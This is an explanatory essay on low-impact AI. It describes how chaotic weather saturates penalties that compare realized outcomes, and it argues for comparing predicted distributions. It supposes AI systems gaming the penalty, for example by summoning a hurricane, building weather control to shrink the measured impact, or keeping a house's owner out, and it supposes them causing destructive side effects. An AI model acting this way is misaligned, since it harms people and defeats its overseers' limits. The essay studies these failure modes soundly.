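# Measuring AI impact on predicted distributions rather than realized world states

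## What is an impact penalty, and why does chaos defeat the obvious version?

An impact penalty is a term that designers subtract from an AI system's objective in proportion to how much the system's action changes the world. The system is still rewarded for doing its task, but it loses reward for its other effects. The idea comes from AI safety research, as a way to get useful work out of a powerful system whose goal nobody has managed to specify completely. Any such penalty needs a measure of change, and the most obvious measure fails in a world with chaotic weather.

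### Why penalise side effects in general?

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) begins with goals that sound harmless, such as filtering the spam in an account or curing a person's cancer. A weak system would pursue these goals roughly as its designers intended, but a very powerful one could stop the spam by shutting down the internet and destroy the cancer cells by killing the patient. The usual remedy is to add clauses to the goal that forbid killing people, imprisoning them or reducing their liberty, but designers have to add more clauses as the system gains new ways of affecting people. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues) gives the example of a system that builds a house for a homeless family and should not strip the neighbours' houses for materials. A designer can add a penalty for doing that, but only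 if someone anticipates the problem.

*Low impact*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, gives a reason to hope that a general rule is easier to state than a list of forbidden effects. Such a list depends on which parts of the world matter to people, and human values are complicated. The list also goes out of date when the AI becomes able to affect something that isn't on it. "Change few things" might have a much simpler core. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) adds that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a penalty on large changes can serve as a coarse stand-in for everything the designer forgot to mention. It is coarse because many large changes are good.

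### The objective and its baseline

Armstrong and Levinstein write the AI's objective as

U = u − μR

Here u is the ordinary goal, such as making paperclips. R is a penalty that grows with the AI's impact, and μ sets how heavily that penalty counts against the goal. The goal u has a ceiling, set low enough that the AI can get close to it without much difficulty. In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, an earlier post on the same idea, a paperclip maker's score rises with each clip up to a thousand and then stays flat. R has no ceiling. Without this asymmetry, an AI could accept an enormous penalty in exchange for an even larger number of paperclips.

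Measuring impact also requires a baseline to compare against. Armstrong and Levinstein use the world in which the AI never turns on. To define that world precisely, they have the AI's activation signal travel along a wire through a noisy environment, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X (not-X) is the event that it doesn't. A low-impact AI leaves the world given X "not too dissimilar" from the world given ¬X.

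The gas is there because the probability of an event A given ¬X is the probability of both together divided by the probability of ¬X. If the AI were certain to start, this would mean dividing by zero, since ¬X would have probability zero. Any chance of ¬X above zero is enough, even one in a million, because its size drops out of the conditional probability. The probability of X can therefore be just below 1, so the AI almost always starts.

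One complication is that people who find their AI has failed to start will probably check the wire and try again, so the world given ¬X may soon contain the AI after all. Armstrong and Levinstein point to possible fixes for this. They also suggest sealing the AI in a box, to stop outsiders from seeing whether it is on rather than to stop it from acting. Any visible difference between the two worlds then comes from the AI's decisions, not from the news that the AI exists.

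Most later work uses simpler baselines. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) compares three of them in small simulated grid worlds: the state the world started in, the state it would have reached had the AI done nothing from the beginning (inaction), and the state it would reach if the AI did nothing from the latest step onward (stepwise inaction). The starting state is a poor baseline when the world changes by itself, because the AI is penalized for changes it didn't cause. Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline, since an AI that stops acting while driving a car on a highway will probably crash, as Lindner and colleagues observe. Even measures that focus on irreversible damage, such as those in the review *Low impact agency* (2023), compare the state of the world that results from the AI's actions with a baseline state.

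### The obvious penalty

Once a baseline is chosen, the crudest version of R would count the things an action affects. This fails because every action affects every particle in its future light cone, the region of space and time that a flash of light from the action could reach, so every action gets the full count. In Arbital's example, twitching your thumb moves atoms, and their gravitational ripples will eventually exert infinitesimal forces on atoms at the other side of the galaxy. The same is true of every transistor that switches while the AI deliberates.

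We call this failure saturation. Every action gets about the same, maximal penalty, so the penalty no longer affects the AI's choice. In the thumb case, the saturation is qualitative. It occurs even without chaos, because the penalty depends on *whether* an action makes a difference to a particle.

It also has a natural cure, which is to ask how big the difference is. An infinitesimal force moves a distant atom an infinitesimal way and adds next to nothing to a total. Arbital therefore supposes, for the sake of argument, that the AI has a sensible notion of distance between any two outcomes, one that adds up how far things have moved whether the AI's model of the world contains atoms, quarks or chess pieces. (The article admits that this is already asking for a lot.) Let π₀ be the policy of doing nothing, πₖ any other policy, and o the outcome. The penalty for πₖ is then proportional to

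E[ ‖(o | π₀) − (o | πₖ)‖ ]

The double bars denote the distance between the two outcomes, and E denotes the average over everything that might happen, so the formula gives the expected distance between outcomes. The order of operations matters. The formula first measures the distance between a world with the action and a world without it, and then averages those distances. On a quiet tabletop, this gives sensible penalties. Moving a cup gets a small penalty, smashing the table gets a larger one, and self-replicating machines that eat the house get a very large one.

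### What chaos does to small differences

A system is chaotic when tiny differences in its starting state grow quickly into large ones. In the textbook case the growth is exponential, so a difference of size δ₀ becomes roughly δ₀e^(λt) after time t, where λ is the growth rate. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, reports the meteorologist Edward Lorenz's estimate that errors in forecasting the position and strength of low-pressure systems double about every three days. At that rate, an error of one part in a million grows as large as the quantity being forecast after about twenty doublings, or two months. Errors in single clouds double faster, and errors in the small eddies inside clouds double faster still.

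The difference between two states of the atmosphere can only grow so large. Lorenz proposed in 1969 that two nearly identical states of such a fluid come to differ as much as two states picked at random within a fixed time, however closely they match at first. Palmer illustrates this with a sum. If a weather model forecasts well for 7 days, halving its grid spacing adds 3.5 days, and each further halving adds half as much time as the one before, the forecast reaches 7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + … days, which never exceeds 14. Day-to-day weather is in fact predictable for around two weeks on average.

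Researchers disagree about whether a literal butterfly can set this off. Pielke, Shen and Zeng (2024), in *Butterfly effects*, argue that a butterfly in Brazil can't cause a tornado in Texas, because friction between molecules damps out such a small motion. Palmer, in a reply also titled *Butterfly effects* (2024), answers that no rigorous proof or disproof exists, and that recent work suggests the large-scale flow may be sensitive even to the motions of individual molecules. Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, take a position between these two. They simulated a simplified model of turbulence that tracks motion at many scales without any spatial layout, and disturbed it at a scale where viscosity dominates. The disturbance first shrank, in some cases by several orders of magnitude, then grew exponentially. So the literal butterfly effect is "theoretically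 possible", but the early shrinkage can make the effect of the flap indistinguishable from thermal noise, the random jostling of molecules.

That qualifies the claim that any act disturbs all later weather, but it doesn't help the penalty much. Most things worth asking an AI to do involve motors, lorries, waste heat or people changing their plans, all of which move far more air than a butterfly does. Noise can also drive two worlds apart by itself. When Valadão and colleagues started two runs of their model from exactly the same state but gave them different thermal noise, the runs still drifted apart. If the world with the action and the world without it each get their own noise, they will end up far apart whatever the AI does.

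### How a hurricane comes to cost no more than a sneeze

One of Arbital's tasks is painting cars pink. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the distance between two outcomes can reach about 100, the typical distance between two unrelated states of the atmosphere. The AI can choose to do nothing, to paint the cars in the ordinary way and reach most of them, or to steer a hurricane into the region first, which empties the streets and lets it reach every car.

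Ordinary painting moves some air. Within weeks that small difference spreads through the weather, and a year later practically every air molecule is somewhere other than where it would have been. The distance from the do-nothing outcome is then about 100, as it would be after a sneeze. Adding the hurricane leaves the distance at about 100, because the huge quantity of air it moves would have been displaced by then anyway.

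| Policy | Task score u | Distance from doing nothing | U if μ = 0.001 | U if μ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paint normally | 0.9 | 100 | 0.8 | −1.1 |
| Paint with a hurricane | 1.0 | 100 | 0.9 | −1.0 |

The AI summons the hurricane when μ is below 0.01 and does nothing when μ is above 0.01. No value of μ makes ordinary painting the best option, because both ways of painting carry the same penalty and the hurricane always scores 0.1 higher. If thermal noise differs between the two worlds, doing nothing also gets a distance of 100, and then even a huge μ doesn't stop the AI from summoning the hurricane.

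Arbital calls this problem "permissiveness inside chaotic systems". It is a quantitative form of saturation, and measuring the size of the changes doesn't fix it because the changes really are large. Lindner and colleagues conclude more generally that in an environment highly sensitive to ordinary actions, the agent either doesn't act at all or acts with too little restraint. Armstrong and Levinstein had already worried that as μ was lowered step by step from a safe, high value, the agent might go straight from doing nothing to being dangerous, with no useful setting in between.

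The equality in the table is only approximate, because a hurricane that hits a city knocks down buildings, and a distance that gave buildings enough weight would register the damage. But undirected chaos also moves storms around, so the comparison between ordinary painting and doing nothing already includes towns that a storm wrecks in only one of the two worlds. Armstrong and Levinstein give an example that doesn't involve weather. An AI makes breakfast on election day for a capricious voter, who votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits. The election is so close that Alice wins. The breakfast has changed the government, but they think it shouldn't count as high impact, because all sorts of minor things could have swung a vote that close.

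Lindner and colleagues argue that describing the world more coarsely, such as by regional weather instead of molecules, doesn't solve the problem. The dynamics stay just as sensitive, and the results can show up in the coarse description too, so it might rain on Tuesday in one world and not in the other. A designer could make the AI bad at foreseeing detailed consequences, but the AI needs foresight to avoid side effects. Lindner and colleagues instead favour a measure that distinguishes a harmless change in the weather from a hurricane. That may well be necessary, though it brings back the judgements about good and bad that the penalty was supposed to spare the designer.

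A very capable AI might even find a way to reduce the distance, which would be worse. Arbital describes an AI that sets up a weather-control system so that its further actions no longer disturb the weather. A commenter on *The mathematics of reduced impact* expected such an AI to use nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel butterfly effects.

### Comparing predictions instead

Armstrong and Levinstein ask what changes one could predict in advance from knowing that the AI is on, rather than how different the worlds with and without it will be. The procedure in *The mathematics of reduced impact* is to estimate how probable each kind of world is if the AI runs, estimate separately how probable it is if the AI doesn't, and then take the difference. Estimating the difference directly runs into what the post calls a "problem with chaos". Someone who suspects that switching on the AI will move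 a hurricane will estimate a large difference between the two worlds, even with no idea where the hurricane will go. With separate estimates, that person's forecast for any given coast is the same whether or not the AI runs, so the difference is close to zero. If the AI steers a hurricane on purpose, the forecast does change, so the steering is still penalized. Taylor and colleagues describe the same approach as measuring the divergence between two predicted distributions, one for the AI's policy and one for doing nothing.

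Arbital mentions the patch of counting only the impacts that someone can foresee, but with two reservations. The rule seems to confuse predictions about the world with the world itself, and it might let an AI release poison into the environment as long as the AI didn't know who would get hurt.

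## How does comparing predictions differ from comparing outcomes?

Both comparisons involve averaging and measuring a distance, but comparing predictions averages first, while comparing outcomes measures the distance first. For example, the separate estimates in Armstrong's 2012 post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, define the impact on a kind of world W as |P(W | X) − P(W | ¬X)|, where each probability is already an average over everything that might happen.

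### Three ways to measure the same action

Let Oₐ be the outcome if the AI takes some action, and O₀ the outcome under the baseline. Nobody knows either outcome in advance, so each has a predicted distribution, Pₐ and P₀ respectively. Let d be a distance between two outcomes. Designers can then measure impact in three ways.

The expected distance between outcomes, which is Arbital's formula, measures first and averages afterwards:

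E[ d(Oₐ, O₀) ]

The distance between expected outcomes averages first and measures afterwards:

‖E[Oₐ] − E[O₀]‖

Comparing averages only works if the outcomes are described by numbers. For example, a storm in Florida and a storm in Texas can be averaged only if their locations are given as coordinates.

The distance between predicted distributions compares the whole spread of predictions in the two cases:

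D(Pₐ, P₀)

The last two formulas compare predictions, and the first compares outcomes. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, mark this distinction by calling a distance between two distributions "simple" and a distance between two random variables "compound". Unlike a simple distance, a compound distance depends on which values of the two variables occur together.

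D can stand for many things, but two distances matter most here. Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event. To calculate it for a list of possible outcomes, take the difference in probability for each outcome, ignore the signs, add the differences up and halve the total. It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no outcome in common. (Some authors leave out the halving, as Gibbs and Su warn, so their version runs to 2.)

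Earth mover's distance treats one distribution as heaps of earth and the other as the heaps to be made from them. It is the least work needed to make the change, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it travels. Rubner, Tomasi and Guibas (2000), in *The Earth Mover's Distance as a Metric for Image Retrieval*, used it to search for pictures with similar colours. They call the distance between two single colours the "ground distance" and use it to compute the distance between whole distributions of colours. An impact measure would likewise use a distance between single outcomes to compute the distance between distributions of outcomes.

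Jacobs (2024) proves in *Drawing with Distance* that total variation is a special case of the earth mover's distance, in which any two different outcomes count as exactly 1 apart. Total variation therefore measures how much probability has moved, but not how far. If a storm was certain to hit region 3 of a coast and the AI diverts it, total variation is 1 whether the storm goes to region 4 or region 10. The earth mover's distance, counted in regions, is 1 in the first case and 7 in the second.

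### The hurricane and the ten regions

Suppose a hurricane will strike one of ten regions next year, each with probability 0.1. The AI disturbs the air about as much as a sneeze would. This changes the weather so thoroughly that knowing where the storm would have struck doesn't help predict where it will strike now, so each region still has probability 0.1.

Two outcomes are 1 apart if the storm hits different regions and 0 apart if it hits the same one. The expected distance between outcomes is therefore the chance that the sneeze changes the region. Wherever the storm lands, there is a one in ten chance that it would have landed there without the sneeze, so the expected distance is 0.9. The total variation between the two forecasts is 0, because both give every region a one in ten chance.

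Suppose the AI deliberately steers the storm to region 3. There is still a one in ten chance that the storm would have gone there by itself, so the expected distance is again 0.9. But the probability that region 3 gets hit has risen from 0.1 to 1, and no other event's probability has changed by more, so total variation rises to 0.9. The AI is therefore penalized equally for an unforeseeable accident and an attack if we compare outcomes, but only for the attack if we compare predictions.

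The expected distance is 0.9 whatever the AI does with its storm, as long as the baseline storm is equally likely to hit any region and is independent of the AI's storm. If the AI only doubled the probability of the storm hitting region 3, from 0.1 to 0.2, the total variation would be 0.1, but the expected distance would still be 0.9.

A more informative distance makes the comparison of outcomes look worse. Put the ten regions in a row along a coast, number them 1 to 10, and let the distance between two outcomes be the number of regions between the landfalls. All three quantities now have a value for each action, in regions:

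| Action | Distance between expected outcomes | Earth mover's distance | Expected distance between outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneeze | 0 | 0 | 3.30 |
| Double the odds for region 3 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 3.28 |
| Steer to region 3 | 2.50 | 3.10 | 3.10 |
| Toss a coin and steer to region 5 or 6 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.50 |

In the last column, sneezing receives the largest penalty of the listed actions. Steering the storm to region 3 receives a smaller penalty, and steering it to the middle of the coast a smaller one still, because the middle is never very far from wherever the storm would have gone. An AI with this penalty would have a reason to take control of the hurricane after sneezing.

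Averaging only one of the two worlds doesn't help either. Arbital considers measuring how far atoms end up from their *mean* expected positions under inaction. On the coast, the mean position is 5.5. A storm that the AI leaves alone lands 2.5 regions from that point on average, while a storm that the AI pins to region 5 lands only half a region away. The AI would therefore reduce its penalty by forcing the world towards the average expected under inaction, so the baseline needs to keep its spread of outcomes too.

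### Why the three measures always come in the same order

In every row of the table the numbers never fall from left to right. This holds generally, provided that d is the ordinary length of the difference between two lists of numbers, or any other length that obeys the same rules. With W for the earth mover's distance:

‖E[Oₐ] − E[O₀]‖ ≤ W(Pₐ, P₀) ≤ E[ d(Oₐ, O₀) ]

The second inequality is easier to prove. Each way the future might go has some probability and leads to one outcome without the action and another with it. We can draw an arrow from the first outcome to the second. Together, the arrows form a plan for turning P₀ into Pₐ, since their starting points are distributed as P₀ and their endpoints as Pₐ. Their average length, weighted by probability, is the expected distance between outcomes. The earth mover's distance is the smallest average length that any such plan can have, so it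 can't be more than the expected distance between outcomes.

To prove the first inequality, we use the plan whose arrows have the shortest average length. That length is the earth mover's distance. The gap between the two average outcomes is the length of the average arrow, taking direction into account. This is at most the average length of the arrows, because arrows that point in different directions can cancel. For example, two arrows of length 5 that point in opposite directions average to zero, although their average length is 5. The gap is therefore at most the earth mover's distance.

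Total variation is likewise a lower bound on the chance that the two outcomes differ. *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) defines both distances by considering every way of matching the two distributions. The earth mover's distance is the least possible average distance between matched outcomes, and total variation is the least possible chance of a mismatch. In the hurricane example, every storm could be matched with one in the same region, leaving no mismatches. A total variation of 0 means only that such a matching exists, so the storm could still have hit a different region.

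For any given measure of distance between outcomes, comparing predictions is never stricter than comparing outcomes. It is more lenient wherever outcomes in the two worlds are actually linked less closely than the best available matching would link them. The designers wanted this leniency for effects like those of a sneeze, but it can also extend to real harms.

The two values can differ only if the outcome is uncertain in both worlds. If the AI is certain to steer the storm to region 3, every arrow has to end there and only one plan is possible, which is why 3.10 appears twice in the third row of the table.

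### Which world goes with which?

Unlike the other two measures, the expected distance between outcomes requires a predictor to supply a joint distribution, which gives a probability to each *pair* of outcomes, such as the storm hitting region 2 without the sneeze and region 7 with it. The separate forecasts for the two cases, called the marginal distributions, don't determine these probabilities.

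In the sneeze example, both forecasts give each region probability 0.1. If we count any change of region as a distance of 1, the expected distance between outcomes can be anything from 0 to 1 without either forecast being wrong. It is 0 if the sneeze never changes where the storm goes, 0.9 if the two storms are independent, and 1 if the sneeze always moves the storm to the next region, with region 10 wrapping round to region 1.

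Experiments may not be able to show which story is true. Economists and medical statisticians have studied this problem for decades because it arises whenever they test a treatment, such as a drug. Each patient would have one outcome with the drug and one without it, but nobody can observe both. Suppose half the patients recover in the group that gets the drug, and half recover in the group that doesn't. The drug may have no effect, or it may save everyone who would have died and kill everyone who would have recovered. Both possibilities fit the trial's results, however many patients it includes.

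*Sharp Bounds on the Distribution of Treatment Effects and Their Statistical Inference* (Fan and Park, 2010) makes the general point for ideal randomized experiments. The treated group shows the distribution of outcomes with the treatment, and the control group shows the distribution without it. But the groups are independent samples of different people, so they carry no information about how the two outcomes are related in the same person. *Partial Identification of Distributional Treatment Effects in Panel Data* (2024) notes that the mean effect doesn't require this information, only the two marginal distributions. The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, however the outcomes are paired. An average distance does depend on the pairing, because distances drop the signs that let differences cancel.

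Experiments give a range for the probability that a person would have one particular result without the treatment and another with it. If p is the probability of the first result without the treatment and q is the probability of the second with it, the probability that one person would have had both lies between p + q − 1 (or 0, if that is negative) and the smaller of p and q. *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2024) gives an example with outcomes 0, 1 and 2. In that example, the trial data allow the share of people whom the treatment would badly hurt, by taking them from 2 to 0, to be anything from 20% to 50%. More data of the same kind wouldn't narrow this range.

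Clements, Heckman and Smith (1994), in *Making the Most Out Of Social Experiments*, studied the earnings and employment of women in an experiment on an American job-training programme. They show that even under ideal conditions, such experiments generally identify the mean impact but not the median impact or the distribution of impacts. The published version, *Making The Most Out Of Programme Evaluations and Social Experiments* (Heckman, Smith and Clements, 1997), reports that the classical inequalities reveal little about the distribution of impacts. But these inequalities can rule out the theory that the programme had the same effect on everyone, as *Bounds on Distributional Treatment Effect Parameters using Panel Data* (2020) points out. Fan and Park show that facts about the participants, such as their age or schooling, generally narrow the range. Researchers have since used the method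 to measure harm, and *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) surveys work that bounds the share of people who end up worse off with a treatment than without it.

To get plausible results for the training programme, Clements and her colleagues had to assume a strong positive link between the two outcomes: a woman who would earn well without the training would also earn well with it. That is reasonable for people, who bring the same abilities to both situations, but much less so for weather, because chaos destroys this kind of link. A year after the sneeze, the storm that occurs may have no connection to the one that would have occurred without it.

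One way to pair outcomes with and without an action is to start two copies of the world in the same state, add the action to one, and let both run. In a deterministic world this gives a definite answer, and a programmer can do it in a simulation by using the same random numbers in both runs. But the penalty then depends on a part of the model that no observation can check. Two simulators could give identical forecasts for every action but assign the random numbers to storms differently, and they would then give an AI different penalties for the same small action.

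The pairing also explains why doing nothing got the full distance of 100 in the hurricane-and-cars example if thermal noise differed between the two worlds. Giving each world its own noise is one way to pair them, and it puts two copies of the same world far apart. Comparing predictions against an inaction baseline always gives inaction a penalty of 0, because it compares P₀ with itself.

### Coarse-graining the world

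To turn the comparison of predictions into a penalty, designers have to decide what the predictions are about. Complete descriptions of the world don't work because each one either includes a running AI or doesn't, so it has probability 0 in one of the two cases. The two distributions therefore have no outcome in common, and the total variation between them is 1 for every action, even if the AI switches on and then sits still. This saturates the penalty even without any differences in the weather.

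Armstrong and Levinstein deal with this by coarse-graining, which means treating worlds as the same when they agree on a chosen list of variables. They suggest a list of millions or even billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the average brightness of the night at the South Pole, the speed at which Jupiter's moon Io rotates, and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Write V for the values of all these variables in a given world. Worlds with the same V belong to the same cell, and the penalty is the largest change in the probability of any cell:

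R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

The variables are chosen in the hope that an AI can't gain much power without disturbing some of them, so they don't have to matter to anyone. They don't need careful definitions either. The stock exchange, for example, can be defined as whatever signal comes down a particular wire. The wire might carry noise in a world with no stock exchange, but that isn't a problem as long as the same rule classifies the worlds with and without the AI. The penalty has to act early, because an AI that had already taken over could set the variables to any values it liked.

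Designers must leave out any variable that directly reveals whether the AI is on, such as its own electricity consumption. They can include a whole county's consumption if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. A single revealing variable would ruin a measure based on total variation. If the variable is always "on" with the AI and "off" without it, total variation is at its maximum of 1 before the AI has done anything, so even an AI takeover of the world wouldn't increase it.

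Armstrong and Levinstein's formula takes a maximum over single cells, unlike total variation, and the difference between the two grows with the number of variables. A hundred yes-or-no variables produce 2¹⁰⁰ cells, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, almost all with tiny probabilities. Suppose the baseline spreads its probability evenly over 500,000 cells, and an AI's plan moves all of it evenly to 500,000 others. Total variation is 1, because nothing that was possible before is possible now. But R is only 0.000002, the most that any cell's probability has changed.

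Armstrong and Levinstein use many variables because they expect a longer list to make it harder for the AI to have a large impact undetected. That is true with total variation, because a finer description can reveal new differences but never hide old ones. With the maximum over cells, however, extra variables can split a large change into pieces too small to register. The formula would still detect an AI that forces the future into one particular cell, which may be the takeover the formula's designers had in mind. It could miss an AI that makes the world unrecognizable but leaves the details uncertain. Armstrong and Levinstein say that "softer" versions of the maximum could also work, and adding up the differences, as total variation does, seems the better choice.

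Both versions also have an upper bound, because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. In the general framework, R is meant to be unbounded. A large μ can make even the maximum measured impact unattractive to the AI, but once a plan reaches that maximum, making it more destructive doesn't increase the penalty.

### Why the standard divergence becomes infinite

Statisticians often compare distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has no ceiling. For distributions p and q it is

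D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) )

with the sum taken over all outcomes x. Roughly, it measures how badly q would serve as a forecast if p were the truth. If q gives probability 0 to something that p considers possible, the fraction has 0 underneath, and the divergence is infinite.

X, the event that the AI's activation signal gets through, has probability 1 in one distribution and 0 in the other. The divergence between them would therefore be infinite however little the AI did, so Armstrong and Levinstein reject it.

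Coarse-graining can remove X from the description, but the divergence can still be infinite when an action rules out an outcome. If the AI steers the hurricane to region 3 for certain, it gives the other nine regions probability 0, and the divergence of the baseline from the AI's forecast is infinite. The divergence of the AI's forecast from the baseline is only log 10, or about 2.3. If the AI steers with 99.9% reliability instead, the infinite divergence falls to about 5.9. The penalty would therefore be moderate or infinite depending on how the AI treats the last 0.1% of probability.

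Arbital describes a proposed impact penalty of this kind, written on a whiteboard as a fraction whose denominator could come very close to zero. The denominator alarmed Yudkowsky. An AI with that penalty would have put all its effort into making tiny probabilities of enormous penalties even tinier. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest looking for a bounded divergence instead, but don't settle on one. Total variation stays finite here, and so does the earth mover's distance if there is a limit to how far apart two outcomes can be.

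### The earth mover's version

Taylor and colleagues give the proposal a form closer to current machine learning. Their V summarizes the world in a few key features, which designers might pick by hand or extract from the system's world model. The system learns to predict which state follows from each policy. The penalty is a divergence, such as the earth mover's distance, between the distribution of V that the system predicts under its policy and the one it predicts under inaction.

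The earth mover's distance has the clearest advantage over a cell-by-cell comparison when the variable is continuous. Air pressure in Dhaka, for example, has to be divided into bins before anyone can count cells, as Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge. Rubner and colleagues point out that, for image colours, wide bins hide real differences and narrow bins separate nearly identical colours, which a bin-by-bin method then treats as completely different. With air pressure, a change too small for anyone to feel could then count as much as a cyclone. The earth mover's distance avoids this problem with narrow bins, because moving probability to a neighbouring bin adds almost nothing to the distance.

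The drawback is that the designer has to choose the ground distance. If V includes both air pressure and population, the designer must decide how many units of pressure count as much as one human life. Total variation avoids that question by treating all differences alike, but it still depends partly on the designer's values, because the list of variables reflects a view about what to monitor.

Taylor and colleagues think the main problem is that the measure doesn't separate a task's intended consequences from its side effects. If the system builds a house, the owner will normally live in it, which changes the owner's career and the local economy, and all of that counts as impact. The system might get a lower penalty by building the house and then keeping the owner out. They suggest that a causal model could help by identifying effects that follow from the completed task and exempting them,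 although some of these effects are unwelcome, such as the house later collapsing.

### A gamble with a town

So far the two comparisons of predictions have mostly given the same result. They give different results when an action changes the spread of outcomes but not their average, as the coin toss in the last row of the coastal table did.

Suppose a town's population would stay at 10,000 if the AI did nothing. The AI considers a plan that has a 50% chance of leaving the town empty and a 50% chance of doubling its population to 20,000. The expected population under the plan is ½ × 0 + ½ × 20,000 = 10,000, the same as if the AI did nothing. The distance between expected outcomes is therefore 0, and a penalty based on it would not discourage the gamble. The earth mover's distance is 10,000 people, since all the probability has to move that far in one direction or the other. The expected distance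 between outcomes is also 10,000.

The AI misses the gamble because of what it averages. If the description of the world also has an entry for whether the town is empty, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, the average of that entry rises from 0 to 0.5, and the change reveals the gamble. Similarly, if the hurricane is described by ten entries, one for each region, with a 1 for the region it hits and 0 for the others, the average outcome is the list of ten probabilities, so comparing the averages amounts to comparing the distributions.

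Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal applies this idea on a large scale. It takes a large collection of utility functions, each of which gives every world a score, and measures how much each function's expected score changes on learning that the AI is on. The penalty is the largest change for any of the functions, also allowing for any other facts one might learn. The gamble doesn't change the expected score of a single function such as "number of people in the town", but a large collection is much more likely to contain a function whose expected score does change.

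Gibbs and Su give a theorem showing that the earth mover's distance between two distributions equals the largest difference in average score that any scoring rule can produce, as long as two outcomes' scores never differ by more than the distance between them. In the town, the rule that produces the largest difference scores each outcome by how far the population is from 10,000. Its average is 0 without the AI and 10,000 with the gamble. An AI that compared average scores under every such rule would therefore be calculating the earth mover's distance.

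The total variation distance for the gamble is also large, at its maximum of 1. But it is also 1 for a plan certain to raise the population from 10,000 to 10,001, unless the designer has chosen bins wide enough to group those two numbers together. The earth mover's distance is 1 person for that plan and 10,000 for the gamble.

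## Why do unpredictable effects cancel out?

In the ten-region hurricane example, a sneeze changes where the storm goes but not the forecast for any region. The case for comparing predictions depends on this assumption, which sounds odd. If a storm wouldn't have happened without the sneeze, the sneeze would seem to have made it more likely.

In the talk *Predictability*, Lorenz (1972) asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. He pointed out that if a flap can produce a tornado, it can equally well prevent one. The same goes for the butterfly's other flaps, for millions of other butterflies, and for more powerful creatures, including people. Lorenz proposed that over the years these tiny disturbances make tornadoes neither more nor less frequent, and at most change the order in which weather events occur.

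But why should the tornadoes produced and the tornadoes prevented balance out?

### Depending on a flap without becoming likelier

The philosopher Brett Park (2025), in *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, distinguishes two kinds of dependence. A tornado depends *counterfactually* on a butterfly's flap if it wouldn't have happened without the flap. It depends *probabilistically* on the flap if its probability is different with the flap than without it. Philosophers have long known of cases with only probabilistic dependence. For example, a rooster's crow is good evidence that the sun is about to rise, but silencing the rooster won't delay the sunrise. The butterfly is the reverse case, because the tornado depends on the flap counterfactually but not probabilistically.

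Suppose a butterfly flapped its wings long ago, and a tornado is now hitting a town where the chance of a tornado at this hour is one in a million. Without the flap, there would very probably have been no tornado, because changing the flap would, in Park's image, re-roll the dice for today's weather. But before anyone knew how the weather would turn out, the chance of a tornado was also one in a million with the flap, so the flap looks decisive only because we start from a world where the tornado happened.

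### How different starting points lead to the same odds

A toy system shows how this works. A pointer on a dial has a position from 0 up to 1, with 1 the same place as 0. At every step the position doubles and wraps round, so 0.3 goes to 0.6 and then to 0.2. A "tornado" occurs whenever the pointer is between 0 and 0.1.

Two pointers that start a millionth apart are on nearly opposite sides of the dial after 19 steps.

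Suppose we know only that the pointer is equally likely to start anywhere in an interval 0.001 wide. After 20 steps, that interval has stretched enough to wrap around the dial about 1,049 times. A tenth of each complete lap lies in the tornado zone, so only the incomplete last lap can move the probability of a tornado away from one tenth. That probability is therefore between 0.0999 and 0.1001 for any starting interval of this width. A flap that shifts the interval changes where the pointer ends up from almost every starting position, but the probability of a tornado stays at about one in ten.

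Park describes the same process for the atmosphere. Each possible state of the weather is a point in an enormous space, and a group of similar starting states is a region in it. Chaos pulls individual states apart. It also stretches the whole region into thinner and thinner filaments until they run through the entire space, like a drop of ink stirred into a glass of water. Mathematicians call this *mixing*, and it has an exact definition:

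lim (t → ∞) P(Bₜ | A₀) = P(B)

Here A₀ means that the system starts somewhere in region A, Bₜ means that event B is happening at time t, and P(B) is the long-run probability of B. As time passes, knowing that the system started in A becomes useless for predicting B. For the butterfly, this gives

P(tornado | flap, k) ≈ P(tornado) ≈ P(tornado | no flap, k)

where k is the exact state of everything else in the atmosphere. "Flap" covers many slightly different flaps, and "no flap" covers many slightly different ways of sitting still.

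Park pictures these two groups as cookies with sprinkles. The sprinkles are the starting states that lead to a tornado, and the dough is the starting states that don't. Both cookies have the same proportion of sprinkles, which are tiny, vast in number and scattered at random. Knowing which cookie the world started in therefore doesn't help to predict the tornado, because you would need to know the exact spot on the cookie.

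This argument has a gap, which Park fills in an appendix. Mixing applies to regions that extend in every direction, but holding k fixed leaves a thin slice in which only the butterfly varies. Chaotic systems stretch some differences and shrink others, so a slice that varied only in the shrinking directions would never spread out. Park argues that the butterfly's slice can't be like this if changing the flap can change the tornado at all. In a simulation of Lorenz's three-variable model of convection, a line of starting states spread over the whole set of states that the model keeps visiting. The gap matters less for an impact penalty, since a realistic predictor is uncertain about k too.

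### Random inputs and the trouble with exact states

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a similar claim in 2012 in the discussion under *The mathematics of reduced impact*. He argued that if many chaotic systems receive enough random inputs, they produce an equilibrium distribution, and that changing a few of the inputs, or even making quite large changes, doesn't disturb it. For example, he said that what he does now has no significant effect on the distribution of outcomes when he flips a coin tomorrow, and he thought this would be true even if he were omniscient.

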